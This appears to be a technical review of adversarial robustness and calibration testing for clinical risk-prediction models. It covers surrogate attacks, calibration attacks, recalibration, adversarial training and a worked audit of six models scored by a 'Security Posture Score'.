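An auditor who used only STG as the surrogate would have seen the random forest lose two percentage points of recall and called it robust. With TabNet, the same forest lost 37 points, almost as many as in the direct attack. For XGBoost, an audit with any of the surrogates would have greatly underestimated the weakness. With the best one, TabICL, the model lost 24 points, compared with 45 in the direct attack.

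Even the direct attack may not have found every harmful change. When Djilani and colleagues ran the search for more rounds against two foundation models, recall on WIDS kept falling. XGBoost's 35.7% is therefore better read as an upper limit on its recall under the strongest attack allowed.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained on large numbers of artificial tables. A hospital can use it without retraining it, by supplying a set of labelled patient records, called the context, along with each new patient's data. The model predicts the patient's outcome by comparing that data with the context. Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with contexts of up to 10,000 records.

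TabPFNv2 and TabICL were both fragile. On WIDS, the strongest attack cut TabPFNv2's recall from 70.7% to 30.8% and TabICL's from 75.5% to 30.5%. XGBoost had a higher recall before the attack and kept slightly more of it.

Surrogates are also easy to build with these models, because an attacker needs only some similar records and no training. An attack using a TabPFNv2 surrogate with a tenth of the target's context still reduced the recall of a TabPFNv2 target to 36.9%. With TabICL as both surrogate and target, an attack using a tenth of the context was less effective, leaving recall at 50.4%.

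Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. The first, adversarial fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. Its best version barely helped on WIDS, where recall under attack stayed at 31% to 32%. The second leaves the weights unchanged and replaces records in the context with attacked copies that keep their correct labels. It raised recall under attack to 51.5% for TabPFNv2 and 54.7% for TabICL, with no loss of recall on unaltered records. But TabICL raised more false alarms, and the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 32.2% to 29.4%.

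### Telling a resistant model from a poor surrogate

When a model gets a perfect score against a surrogate attack, an auditor can first check the surrogate. Its accuracy on unaltered records is not enough to show that it produces effective attacks. STG, RLN and TabNet had recalls within about two points of one another, but only TabNet produced attacks that badly reduced the random forest's performance.

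An attack may transfer poorly because it failed on the surrogate. STG kept most of its recall under attack, so few successful changes could carry over to another model. But an attack that succeeds on the surrogate can also transfer poorly. The attack built on TabNet cut TabNet's recall to 5.5% but lowered XGBoost's by only 13 points.

The auditor can therefore test whether the surrogate and the target respond in the same way by changing one vital sign at a time in a sample of records and comparing how the two predicted risks change. In the blood pressure example, the forest's predicted risk would rise once blood pressure passed 180, while the logistic regression's would keep falling. Training the surrogate to reproduce the target's predicted risks instead of the patients' outcomes should bring the two models' predictions closer. Using several surrogates of different designs also makes it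 less likely that they all fail to reproduce the same part of the target's behavior.

A second check is to attack the target using only its outputs, which removes the need for a surrogate. This attack also has to suit the model. In AURORA's case study, zeroth-order optimization changed none of the 1,000 predictions, while another attack, A2PM, changed 89.2%. Zeroth-order optimization estimates the slope by making very small changes to the input, so it probably failed because of the same flat surface that defeats FGSM. A2PM takes account of the data's distribution, and in this test it changed numbers by 0.1% to 20% and swapped categories. The model scored 65 on average over all attacks but 13 in the worst case, so the average hid much of this difference.

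Exact verification can determine whether any change within a given budget would flip a tree-based model's decision for an individual patient. A single tree divides all possible patients into a finite number of boxes, each with its own predicted risk. The changes allowed by the budget also form a box around the patient, so the auditor only has to check whether that box overlaps any box with the opposite decision.

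A forest is harder to attack because many trees contribute to the prediction. If an attacker can change six vital signs, and each has three cut-offs within reach, then each vital sign has four possible intervals. This gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and a computer can test them all. With 20 cut-offs for each vital sign, a single patient has about 86 million combinations.

A lower bound on the risk can avoid much of this work. For each tree, the auditor finds the lowest risk that any allowed change could produce, then averages these minimums over the forest. If the average is 14% and the decision threshold is 10%, no allowed change can lower the patient's risk below the threshold. If the average is 7%, the question remains open, because one tree may reach its minimum only when the heart rate is above 110 and another only when it is below 105, and no single patient can meet both conditions.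 The auditor then has to search the combinations more closely, for example with an optimization program that keeps the trees' requirements consistent.

### Models that respond too little

A model can resist small changes because it hardly responds to any change in its inputs. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' predictions respond when a patient becomes seriously ill. The main task was predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using models trained on MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC database, and on eICU, a collection from many hospitals.

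Pias and colleagues created 177,507 artificial test cases for this task. For most, they took the record of one of five real patients who had survived with healthy vital signs, moved one or more vital signs into a dangerously high or low range, and left the rest unchanged. Other cases had low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. For 12 more, they followed a neural network's gradient to make a healthy patient's record gradually worsen. This method resembles an adversarial attack, except that the prediction is supposed to change.

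Overall, the study found that the mortality models failed to recognize 66% of the injuries in the artificial cases. The table shows the share of cases that three of the models correctly classified as high-risk. An LSTM is a neural network for data recorded over time, and the channel-wise version first processes each vital sign separately.

| Test cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
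|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several abnormal vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual deterioration | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The channel-wise LSTM gave patients who were breathing dangerously fast an average risk of 5%, well below its alert threshold of 22%. It did not respond to dangerously slow breathing. Among the tree models, the random forest responded to most vital signs but not to very fast breathing, and XGBoost barely responded to any. Rebalancing the training data to give deaths more weight made little difference.

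These percentages depend on how Pias and colleagues labelled the cases. They counted every patient with a persistently critical vital sign as a death, though many such patients survive. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases, and the rest were labelled using published normal ranges. Some combinations may also be unrealistic, because one vital sign is extreme while all the others stay normal. A model that missed 60% of these cases would not necessarily miss 60% of real patients in danger.

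Other results do not depend on the exact labels. When six vital signs were all dangerously high, the logistic regression always predicted a lower risk than it did for the healthy patient. This is wrong even if some of those patients would have survived. The model had learned negative weights for 13 of its 17 clinical variables, and a linear model cannot learn that a vital sign is dangerous at both extremes.

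Pias and colleagues warn that training a model for robustness could make it even less responsive. Some training methods limit how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input. This reduces the effect of an attack, but it can also reduce the model's response to a real deterioration in the patient's condition.

A logistic regression shows the trade-off. Suppose it uses six standardized vital signs, each with a weight of 0.3 or −0.3, and predicts a 5% risk for a patient. An attack with an ε of 0.1 can raise her log-odds by 0.18 and her predicted risk to 5.9%. If three vital signs really worsen by two standard deviations each, her log-odds rise by 1.8 and her predicted risk reaches 24%, well above a 10% threshold.

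Suppose a developer divides all the weights by ten and adjusts the intercept so that the patient's risk still starts at 5%. The attack can now raise her risk only to 5.1%, so the model looks much more robust. But the real deterioration raises it only to 5.9%, and nobody gets an alert. The AUROC would not reveal the problem, with or without the attack, because dividing the weights shrinks the gaps between patients' scores and the effect of the attack by the same factor.

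An auditor can catch this by running both kinds of test. Changes within measurement error should rarely alter a decision, whereas a serious deterioration should raise the predicted risk. In the example, the real deterioration moves the log-odds ten times as far as the attack does, both before and after the developer divides the weights. The unchanged ratio shows that the second model is no better at separating illness from noise, and its absolute response to the deterioration is now too small to trigger a warning.

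### How little research concerns risk prediction

Security researchers have paid much less attention to patient records than to medical images. Chang and colleagues collected 101 articles from the previous ten years on the security and privacy of healthcare AI, and report that 41.1% concerned diagnosis from images and 2% disease risk prediction. The percentages may not share a denominator, since 41.1% of 101 is not a whole number, but the difference is too large for this to matter.

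In their review, Chang and colleagues cite only two attacks on the inputs of risk prediction models. One replaced codes in electronic health records, and the other targeted a model that predicts susceptibility to cancer from molecular data. The reviewers found no studies of attacks that extract private information from risk models or make them unavailable.

One experiment tested a backdoor attack on models that predict death in intensive care from 17 features in MIMIC-III. A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that the model later misclassifies any record containing it. The researchers added the pattern only to numerical features that can change during a stay. With 1% of the training records altered, the backdoor worked 94% of the time on a logistic regression and hardly affected its accuracy on normal records. This attack requires access to the training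 data, so the result is weak evidence of how the same model would respond to altered vital signs at the bedside.

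## Why calibration and adversarial robustness are tested together

A model can do well on calibration and badly on adversarial robustness, or the reverse, so an auditor cannot infer either result from the other. But the two properties interact. An attacker can make a model badly calibrated without changing any of the classes it predicts, and some neural networks are worst calibrated on the inputs that are easiest to attack. Another reason to test both is that the usual fix for calibration leaves the ranking of patients as easy to attack as before, and the usual defence against attacks can make calibration worse.

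### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have the event, and two logistic regression models predict it. The first model uses 100 weak predictors, each on average 0.2 units higher in patients who have the event. The second uses one strong predictor, which is on average 2 units higher in those patients. Among patients with the same outcome, every predictor is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the weak predictors are independent of one another.

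For data like these, the correct weight for a predictor equals the difference between the two groups' means, so it is 0.2 for each weak predictor and 2 for the strong one. With these weights and the right intercept, both models are perfectly calibrated, and their ECE is 0 apart from sampling error. They also rank patients equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.92. This follows because, in each model, the score gap between a random patient with the event and a random patient without it averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2.83.

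FGSM shifts each patient's log-odds by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 20 for the first model and 2 for the second. When ε is 0.1, the attack shifts every patient's log-odds by 2 in the first model, which eliminates the average gap of 4, and by only 0.2 in the second.

A third developer takes the second model and divides all its predicted risks by ten. The patients stay in the same order and the attack still pushes the predictor in the same direction, so the AUROC matches the second model's both with and without the attack. But the predicted risks now average 2%, and 20% of patients have the event.

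| Model | ECE | AUROC | AUROC under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weak predictors | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| One strong predictor | 0 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| One strong predictor, risks divided by ten | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

An auditor needs both tests because ECE and AUROC on unaltered records would not distinguish the first two models, and the attack alone would not distinguish the last two. Counting flipped decisions would not help either. At a threshold of 10%, the third model never flags anyone and no attack can change that, so it would get a perfect robustness score even though it is useless.

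### Overconfidence on inputs that are easy to attack

In 2020, Qin and colleagues looked for a link between calibration and adversarial robustness in three image classifiers. For each test image, they used an attack to find approximately the smallest change that would flip the predicted class, measuring size as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They then sorted the images into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest to flip, and compared each classifier's average confidence with its accuracy in each group.

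All three networks were overconfident in every group. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, the easily flipped images generally had the largest calibration errors, and those hardest to flip had errors close to zero. ImageNet generally followed the same trend, except that the group easiest to flip was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's larger training set led to less overfitting. When they trained each network five times, the predictions for easily flipped images varied the most between runs.

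A plausible reason for the link is that if a small change can flip an image's predicted class, the image is close to the boundary between two classes. A model should be unsure there, but an overconfident network still makes confident predictions.

This test would reveal nothing new for a logistic regression, because the smallest input change that moves a patient's predicted risk to 50% is proportional to the absolute value of her log-odds. Sorting patients by robustness therefore gives the same order as sorting them by confidence. The two orders can differ in a neural network, and the attack can then find predictions that are confident but easy to overturn.

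The photographs showed everyday objects, so the same pattern may not occur in patient data. An auditor can repeat the test by finding the smallest ε that changes each patient's decision at the hospital's threshold, sorting the patients into groups by that ε, and calculating the ECE in each group. The 12,395 intensive-care test records in Eniolade's audit could be split into ten groups of about 1,240, but the 114 breast samples are too few to divide this way.

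Qin and colleagues also used this link to improve calibration by modifying label smoothing. Ordinary label smoothing trains a network towards a target slightly below 100% for the correct class, which discourages extreme predictions. Their version lowers the target further for groups of images on which the network is overconfident, which tend to be those whose predictions are easily flipped. This improved calibration, especially on images that differed from the training data.

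### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can also distort a model's confidence while leaving its predicted class unchanged. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tests four ways to do this. An underconfidence attack lowers the model's confidence in its prediction until another class is almost as likely, while an overconfidence attack raises it towards 100%. A maximum miscalibration attack makes correct predictions underconfident and wrong ones overconfident, so the attacker has to know the right answers. A random attack picks an arbitrary target confidence for each input.

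They ran black-box versions of these attacks on a network that classified CIFAR-100 images with 0.881 accuracy. The attacks left its accuracy unchanged by design but raised its ECE as follows.

| Attack | ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.052 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 |

The strongest attack needed a median of about 42 queries per image. The overconfidence attack did less damage because the network was usually right, so high confidence was usually justified. On another dataset, where accuracy was 0.966, the overconfidence attack lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.035 to 0.028.

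These attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, three published detectors separated ordinary black-box attacks from unaltered images with AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00, but their AUROCs for the maximum miscalibration attack were between 0.55 and 0.89.

The figures for 100 classes overstate how much an attack could worsen the calibration of a two-class model. Obadinma and colleagues show that their strongest attack can raise ECE to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. For a two-class model with 90% accuracy, this limit is 0.55, because the confidence in a correct prediction cannot fall below 50% without changing the predicted class.

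Attacks on confidence alone can do more harm in clinical models than in other classifiers. Such an attack leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it only has to keep each risk on the same side of 50%. It could lower a woman's predicted risk of malignancy from 12% to 2%, which would change her operation if the decision threshold were 10%.

A hospital might also use a model's confidence to decide which cases need a doctor. If it accepted the model's reading of a scan only when the confidence was above 90%, an underconfidence attack could send nearly every scan to a radiologist. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, add that an attacker could exploit monitoring. If an organization withdraws a model whenever its calibration deteriorates, an attacker could take the model out of service just by distorting its calibration.

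Emde and colleagues ran their own attacks on an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 2/255, or two levels of pixel brightness. Lowering the model's confidence in the true class, without changing its predicted class, raised its calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23%. Lowering its confidence in whichever class it predicted raised the error to 25.17%. The second attack is more realistic because the attacker does not need to know the true class.

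### Guaranteed limits on the damage

An attack shows that some damage is possible, but a better attack might do more. Researchers use certification to try to prove an upper limit on the damage. Emde and colleagues start with randomized smoothing, which combines the model's predictions for many copies of an image, here 100,000, each with random noise added. From these predictions they calculate a radius within which no change to the image can alter the predicted class, along with upper and lower limits on the model's confidence. Because the guarantee depends on random samples, it holds with high statistical confidence, not certainty.

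They then work out how badly calibrated the predictions could become within those limits. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, so it is worst when every correct prediction has the lowest confidence allowed and every wrong prediction has the highest. Suppose one correct prediction can have a confidence between 0.6 and 0.9, and one wrong prediction can have at most 0.6. The worst Brier score is (0.4² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.26.

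The same confidences do not give the worst ECE. With bins 0.1 wide, both predictions fall in the bin that starts at 0.6. Half of them are correct, so the ECE is only 0.1. If the correct prediction instead has a confidence of 0.7, it moves to the next bin and the errors no longer cancel, which raises the ECE to (0.3 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.45. Finding the worst ECE requires trying different assignments of predictions to bins as well as different confidences.

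Emde and colleagues search these combinations with an optimization program, which can miss the worst one. Their limit on the Brier score is exact for the given confidence limits, but their limit on ECE is approximate. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 models. Certified accuracy is the share of images on which the model is right and no change within the radius can make it wrong. The last two columns give the approximate worst-case ECE after standard adversarial training and after extra training on inputs chosen to damage calibration.

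| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, standard | Worst-case ECE, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The radius limits the total change to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.20 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by less than one brightness level. Even for such faint changes, the worst-case ECE is about 27%, which would concern a hospital. This figure may be high partly because the confidence limits are loose, so the real worst case could be milder. The extra training helped most at the larger radii, but on ImageNet it made a difference of only 1 to 2%.

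### ECE on attacked inputs

An auditor who measures only ECE on unaltered records and AUROC under attack can miss an attack that changes the predicted probabilities without changing how patients are ranked. Suppose an attacker uses the same budget of 0.1 to raise every patient's log-odds by 2 in the model with 100 weak predictors. Like the fraudulent biller's uniform shift described earlier, this leaves the AUROC at 0.92, and the ECE on unaltered records is still 0. But the average predicted risk rises from 20% to about 41%, and the ECE on the altered records is about 0.21.

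Ordinary FGSM would also raise this model's ECE to roughly 0.2, but it would reduce the AUROC to 0.50, so the damage would be clear without ECE. ECE on attacked inputs is therefore most informative when the attack moves all predicted risks in the same direction. An auditor can run the attack once to raise the risks and once to lower them, and report the ratio of observed to expected events each time to show which way the predictions moved. A high ECE under attack does not mean that the model's probabilities are wrong in ordinary use.

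### Recalibration leaves the attack intact

A developer who finds poor calibration can often correct it without retraining the model. Platt scaling, which John Platt devised in 1999, passes the model's score z through a fitted logistic curve:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

The developer chooses the slope a and intercept b that best fit the outcomes of patients outside the training data. If z is the log-odds of the model's prediction, a and b are the calibration slope and intercept described earlier. Van Calster and colleagues used this method to recalibrate ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model.

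Temperature scaling is a simpler version of Platt scaling that divides the log-odds by a single number T. Values of T above 1 make predictions less extreme, which helps when a neural network is overconfident. But a prediction of 50% stays at 50% for any T, so the method cannot correct a model whose predicted risks are all too low. If patients with a predicted risk of 40% have an actual risk of 60%, no positive T can raise the prediction above 50%. Platt scaling can raise it to 60% with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.81.

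Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve. Suppose four groups of ten patients, from lowest to highest score, have 1, 3, 2 and 6 events. The observed frequency falls from 30% to 20% between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and predicts 10%, 25%, 25% and 60%. Isotonic regression can correct errors of almost any shape, as long as they don't change the order of the patients. But it needs more data than Platt scaling, because it estimates each step from the patients in that part of the score range.

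None of these methods is designed to resist attacks. For Platt scaling with a positive slope, a short proof shows that FGSM makes exactly the same changes to the inputs as before. Take any two-outcome model with a differentiable score z(x). The gradient of its loss is

∇L = (p − y)∇z,

where p is the predicted risk and y the outcome, as before. After Platt scaling, the gradient is

∇L′ = (p′ − y) · a · ∇z.

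For each patient, p′ − y has the same sign as p − y, because the outcome alone determines that sign. Since a is positive, every component of the gradient keeps its sign too. FGSM uses only the signs, so it produces the same altered record.

The AUROC under attack is therefore unchanged too. The recalibrated model gives the altered record a score of az + b, which ranks the altered records in the same order as z because a is positive. The same argument applies to projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated-step attack, if it uses the sign of the gradient and starts from the same point. This result does not depend on how well the recalibration worked, so even a large fall in ECE does not change the AUROC under attack.

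Recalibration changes which patients are vulnerable at a fixed threshold. In an earlier example, an attack lowered a woman's log-odds by 0.25 and her predicted risk from 12% to 9.6%, below the 10% threshold. If Platt scaling adds 0.81 to her log-odds, her risk before the attack becomes 23%, and the attack lowers it only to 19%, so her treatment no longer changes. But patients with the event whose original risks were between 4.7% and 6.0% are now just above the threshold, and the same attack can push them below it. The number of vulnerable patients can rise or fall, depending on how many are close to the threshold.

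Isotonic regression needs more care in an audit because its output is a step function. The gradient is zero between steps, so FGSM fails there even if the underlying score is easy to attack. An auditor should attack the uncalibrated score, then measure the effect on the final predicted risk.

Obadinma and colleagues tested recalibrated models against their maximum miscalibration attack. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE on unaltered images from 0.052 to 0.034, but under attack the ECE was slightly higher with scaling (0.643) than without it (0.606). A more flexible method that fits smooth curves had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on unaltered images (0.020) but a higher one under attack (0.681).

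Their defence, compression scaling, kept the ECE under attack to 0.218 by moving low confidences into a higher range. This works if a model is nearly always right, because low confidence is often a sign of an attack in such a model. In a clinical model, a predicted risk near 50% may be correct for a patient, and making it more extreme would mislead her doctor.

### What adversarial training costs

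Adversarial training makes a model more robust by attacking it while it learns. At each step, the developer generates altered copies of the training records, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those copies. In mathematical terms, the training looks for the weights that minimize the average of

max L(x + δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The method usually lowers performance somewhat on unaltered data, and the invented predictors show why. Suppose a logistic regression uses the strong predictor and all 100 weak ones. Its AUROC is 0.98 on unaltered records and 0.82 under FGSM with an ε of 0.1. The attack can raise each weak predictor by 0.1 in one group of patients and lower it by 0.1 in the other, which removes the 0.2 difference between the groups. A model trained on such records relies only on the strong predictor. Its AUROC is lower on unaltered records (0.92)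 but higher under attack (0.90).

The training can also disturb calibration. On the attacked copies, the strong predictor differs by only 1.8 units between the groups, so the model learns a weight of 1.8 instead of 2. The model is well calibrated for attacked patients, but for ordinary patients its predictions are too close to the average, with a calibration slope of 1.11. With an ε of 0.5, the weight would be 1 and the slope 2, which is a serious error.

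Experiments on images give conflicting results. In tests by Emde and colleagues, adversarially trained models were worse calibrated on unaltered images, with a calibration error of 20.69% instead of 3.06% on CIFAR-10 and 9.03% instead of 3.70% on ImageNet. They also cite a 2022 study by Grabinski and colleagues, which found that robust models were better calibrated.

Obadinma and colleagues found mixed results. Their adversarially trained network had a lower ECE on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, 0.035 instead of 0.052, although its accuracy fell from 0.881 to 0.790. On traffic signs, the ECE barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.017. But three robust networks of a different design, made by other researchers, had ECEs between 0.137 and 0.190 on CIFAR-100.

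Adversarial training may make predictions less extreme, which should help an overconfident model and harm one that was already well calibrated. This could explain most of these findings, and Emde and colleagues have some evidence for it. When they altered the images to increase the confidence of their adversarially trained ImageNet model, its calibration error fell from 9.03% to 0.91%, so the model had been underconfident.

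Adversarial training offered some protection against attacks on confidence. The ImageNet attack that lowered confidence in the predicted class raised the adversarially trained model's calibration error from 9.03% to 13.54%, compared with a rise from 3.70% to 25.17% for the ordinary model. The protection was weaker in the experiments by Obadinma and colleagues, where an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network still reached an ECE of 0.431 under their strongest attack.

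A developer who wants both properties can train the model adversarially, then recalibrate it on unaltered records. Platt scaling can correct a slope like the 1.11 in the example and, as argued above, leaves the AUROC under attack unchanged. The developer still needs to repeat both tests after recalibration, because it changes decisions at the hospital's threshold.

### How clinical papers report the two properties

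Some clinical papers from 2026 report both calibration and robustness, but they often test robustness with random noise. In *FUSION-AD*, Iqbal, Arif and colleagues (2026) built models to predict Alzheimer's disease from 2,149 synthetic patient records. They reported an ECE of 0.025 and tested robustness by repeating the random split, removing important features and adding random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the AUROC from about 0.95 to 0.91.

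*A severity-aware multi-task CNN-transformer framework for explainable diabetic foot ulcer triage* (Ather, Fatima and Oropeza Rodríguez, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.032 for a model that classifies photographs of feet. Noise, blur and changes in brightness lowered its accuracy from 0.955 to 0.941. These tests are useful for a model meant for smartphones, where poor lighting and blur are common, but they do not show how a deliberately chosen change to a photograph could affect the model.

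A model that is accurate and well calibrated on ordinary test data can still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* (Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour, glioma and meningioma, on MRI. On 450 test patients, it had an accuracy of 96%, an AUROC of 0.993 and an ECE of 0.0165. FGSM flipped 6.9% of its predictions at an ε of 0.01, 56.7% at 0.03 and 74.3% at 0.05. Random noise of the same size flipped none.

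The size of the scans helps explain the gap. Each patient's input is four volumes of 128 × 128 × 128 points, or about 8.4 million values. For a linear score with equal weights, an attack on that many inputs can shift the score about 2,900 times as far as random noise typically does. Pagonis and colleagues had trained the network with label smoothing to avoid overconfidence, but good calibration on ordinary scans did not make it robust.

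This substitution is easy to overlook because "robustness" has a broad meaning. *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, a 2026 paper on predicting Parkinson's disease, defines a robust model as one that keeps its performance despite noise, adversarial attacks or changes in the data. A model can withstand one of these and fail under another, so a paper should state which it tested.

Other clinical researchers do use gradient attacks. *DFU-GCNet*, another foot ulcer model from 2026, had an accuracy of 0.967 under random noise (standard deviation 0.60) and 0.962 under an FGSM attack (ε = 0.02). If both use the same scale, the attack reduced accuracy slightly more with changes a thirtieth of the size. The paper presents this as confirmation that the network relies on medically relevant shapes, but FGSM alone cannot establish that, as the skin cancer benchmark above showed.

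*Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition* (2026) reports FGSM and PGD attacks on models built from the data of 1,006 patients. PGD used an ε of 0.3 and 20 steps of 0.01 each. Unless it started from a random point, it could move an input by at most 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 allowed. These perturbations are a worst case that real errors would rarely produce, although the paper describes them as mimicking plausible laboratory measurement noise.

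Random noise is still worth testing, and it can damage calibration more than ranking. If a hospital's equipment added noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to each of the 100 weak predictors in the first invented model, the AUROC would fall only from 0.92 to 0.89. But the calibration slope would fall from 1 to 0.74, because the model would use the noisy values as if they were accurate and predict risks that are too extreme. A noise test should therefore measure calibration on the noisy records as well as accuracy or AUROC.

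## An audit of six models, worked through

In a July 2026 preprint, Eniolade uses the Security Posture Score (SPS) to judge whether a hospital should deploy each of six models. The preprint gives the formula, the settings and the score for each test, so a reader can check most of the results by hand. Several of the results depend more on how Eniolade set up the tests than on the models.

### The four tests behind the score

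Each test produces a component score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for safer models. The total is

SPS = 35F + 25M + 20C + 20B,

where F, M, C and B are the component scores for FGSM, membership inference, calibration and the boundary walk.

The FGSM test has the largest weight. The auditor fits a surrogate logistic regression to 30% of the training data, uses its gradient to alter 100 randomly chosen test records, and measures how far the target model's AUROC falls. The component score is 1 minus the fall. The budget ε is 0.15 in each feature's original units for the breast cancer data and 0.05 standard deviations for the intensive-care data.

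Membership inference (MI) is a privacy attack in which someone who has a patient's record tries to work out whether it was in the model's training data. If the model was trained only on patients with HIV, a correct "yes" reveals the diagnosis. The attack can work because models are often more confident about records they were trained on. To detect this difference, the auditor trains four random forests, called shadow models, on known records. The auditor then trains a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs for records in their training data from their outputs for other records, and applies it to the target model. If the classifier is right a fraction a of the time, the component score is 1 − 2(a − 0.5), so accuracy equal to guessing gives the model a score of 1 and perfect accuracy gives it 0.

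The calibration test computes ECE with ten equal-width bins and converts it to a score of 1 − 12 × ECE, with a minimum of 0. Each 0.01 of ECE lowers the total by 2.4 points, and a model with an ECE of 0.083 or more scores 0 on this test.

The boundary walk starts from 50 test patients whom the model classifies correctly. For each one, the auditor finds the nearest test patient with the opposite outcome and moves the first patient's values towards the second's in steps of 0.05. The walk ends when the predicted class changes or after 100 steps, and the component score is the average number of steps divided by 100. Eniolade adapted the walk from a published attack that also searches along the boundary for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The simplified version moves in only one fixed direction, so it can overestimate a patient's distance from the boundary.

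Models that total 80 or more are rated PRODUCTION, those from 65 to just under 80 are rated CONDITIONAL, and those below 65 are rated NOT RECOMMENDED.

### Scores for the six models

Eniolade trained three models on each dataset: a logistic regression with no defence, a random forest with Platt scaling, and an XGBoost model with adversarial training. The ECE values in the table come from reversing the calibration formula, ECE = (1 − C) / 12, except for the intensive care logistic regression. Its calibration score of 0 fits any ECE of 0.083 or more, so the table uses Eniolade's reported ECE of 0.335.

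| Model | FGSM | Membership inference | Calibration | ECE | Boundary walk | SPS | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.032 | 0.974 | 56.84 | NOT RECOMMENDED |
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 71.21 | CONDITIONAL |
| Breast cancer, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.038 | 0.999 | 90.41 | PRODUCTION |
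| Intensive care, logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 55.60 | NOT RECOMMENDED |
| Intensive care, random forest | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.021 | 0.416 | 59.60 | NOT RECOMMENDED |
| Intensive care, XGBoost | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.046 | 0.440 | 77.71 | CONDITIONAL |

For the first row, the calculation is

35 × 0.004 + 25 × 0.991 + 20 × 0.622 + 20 × 0.974 = 0.14 + 24.78 + 12.44 + 19.48 = 56.84.

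The other five totals also match their components, apart from rounding.

XGBoost has the highest total on both datasets, but the defence changes with the type of model, so the audit cannot separate their effects. Eniolade did not test an XGBoost model without adversarial training or a random forest without Platt scaling. Platt scaling cannot explain the random forests' FGSM scores, though, because it leaves the AUROC under attack unchanged.

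### The breast cancer models

The breast cancer logistic regression is well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.032, but has the worst FGSM score of the six models. Its AUROC was above 0.99 before the attack and fell by 0.996, so the ranking was almost completely reversed. An auditor who measured only ECE would have missed this.

The attack was unrealistic, though, because a budget of 0.15 in raw units allows the impossible smoothness values described earlier. The model did fail under such changes, but a hospital cannot infer from that how the model would respond to a plausible error or a careful forgery.

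The boundary walk has the opposite problem. A hundred steps of 0.05 cover 5 units, while mean area alone has a range of more than 2,300. Most of the numerical distance between two patients is in the area features, so a walk from one to the other usually runs out of steps almost where it began. This probably explains why all three breast cancer models have boundary scores of at least 0.974. (If each step instead covered 5% of the way to the other patient, a walk would arrive after 20 steps, and models this accurate could hardly score much above 0.2.)

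The logistic regression's two scores show the effect of feature scale. FGSM moved each record a total distance of about 0.8 units (0.15 × √30) and reversed almost the whole ranking. The boundary walk moved records by up to 5 units but rarely changed a prediction. The walk mostly changed area, whereas FGSM changed smoothness and the other features with tiny ranges by as much as it changed area.

On the standardized intensive-care data, the same 5 units are a large distance. The average walks there lasted 23, 42 and 44 steps, or between 1.2 and 2.2 standard deviations. If the breast cancer XGBoost model had the boundary score of its intensive-care counterpart, its total would fall from 90.4 to 79.2 and lose its PRODUCTION verdict. The random forest would fall from 71.2 to 59.5, from CONDITIONAL to NOT RECOMMENDED. Nobody knows what these models would score on rescaled features, but the choice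 of units can move the totals enough to decide both verdicts.

XGBoost's perfect FGSM scores are also hard to interpret. Eniolade acknowledges that the audit cannot tell whether adversarial training worked or the logistic regression surrogate found no useful direction of attack against a boosted-tree model, but elsewhere in the preprint treats the same scores as confirmation that the training worked. On the breast cancer data, the model may also have learned from training records with every feature shifted by 0.15 to ignore smoothness and rely on area, which the attack barely changes. It would then resist this attack because of the features' units and might still fail one with a realistic budget for each feature.

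Differences in calibration among the three models are too small to interpret. The ECE gap between the logistic regression and the random forest is 0.018, equivalent to about 4.5 points of SPS, and with 114 test samples it could easily be due to chance.

### Why is the intensive-care logistic regression so badly calibrated?

An ECE of 0.335 is strange for an ordinary logistic regression. Fitting the intercept makes the average predicted risk equal the event frequency in the training data, and the test records came from the same hospital. Overestimates and underestimates of risk should therefore roughly balance.

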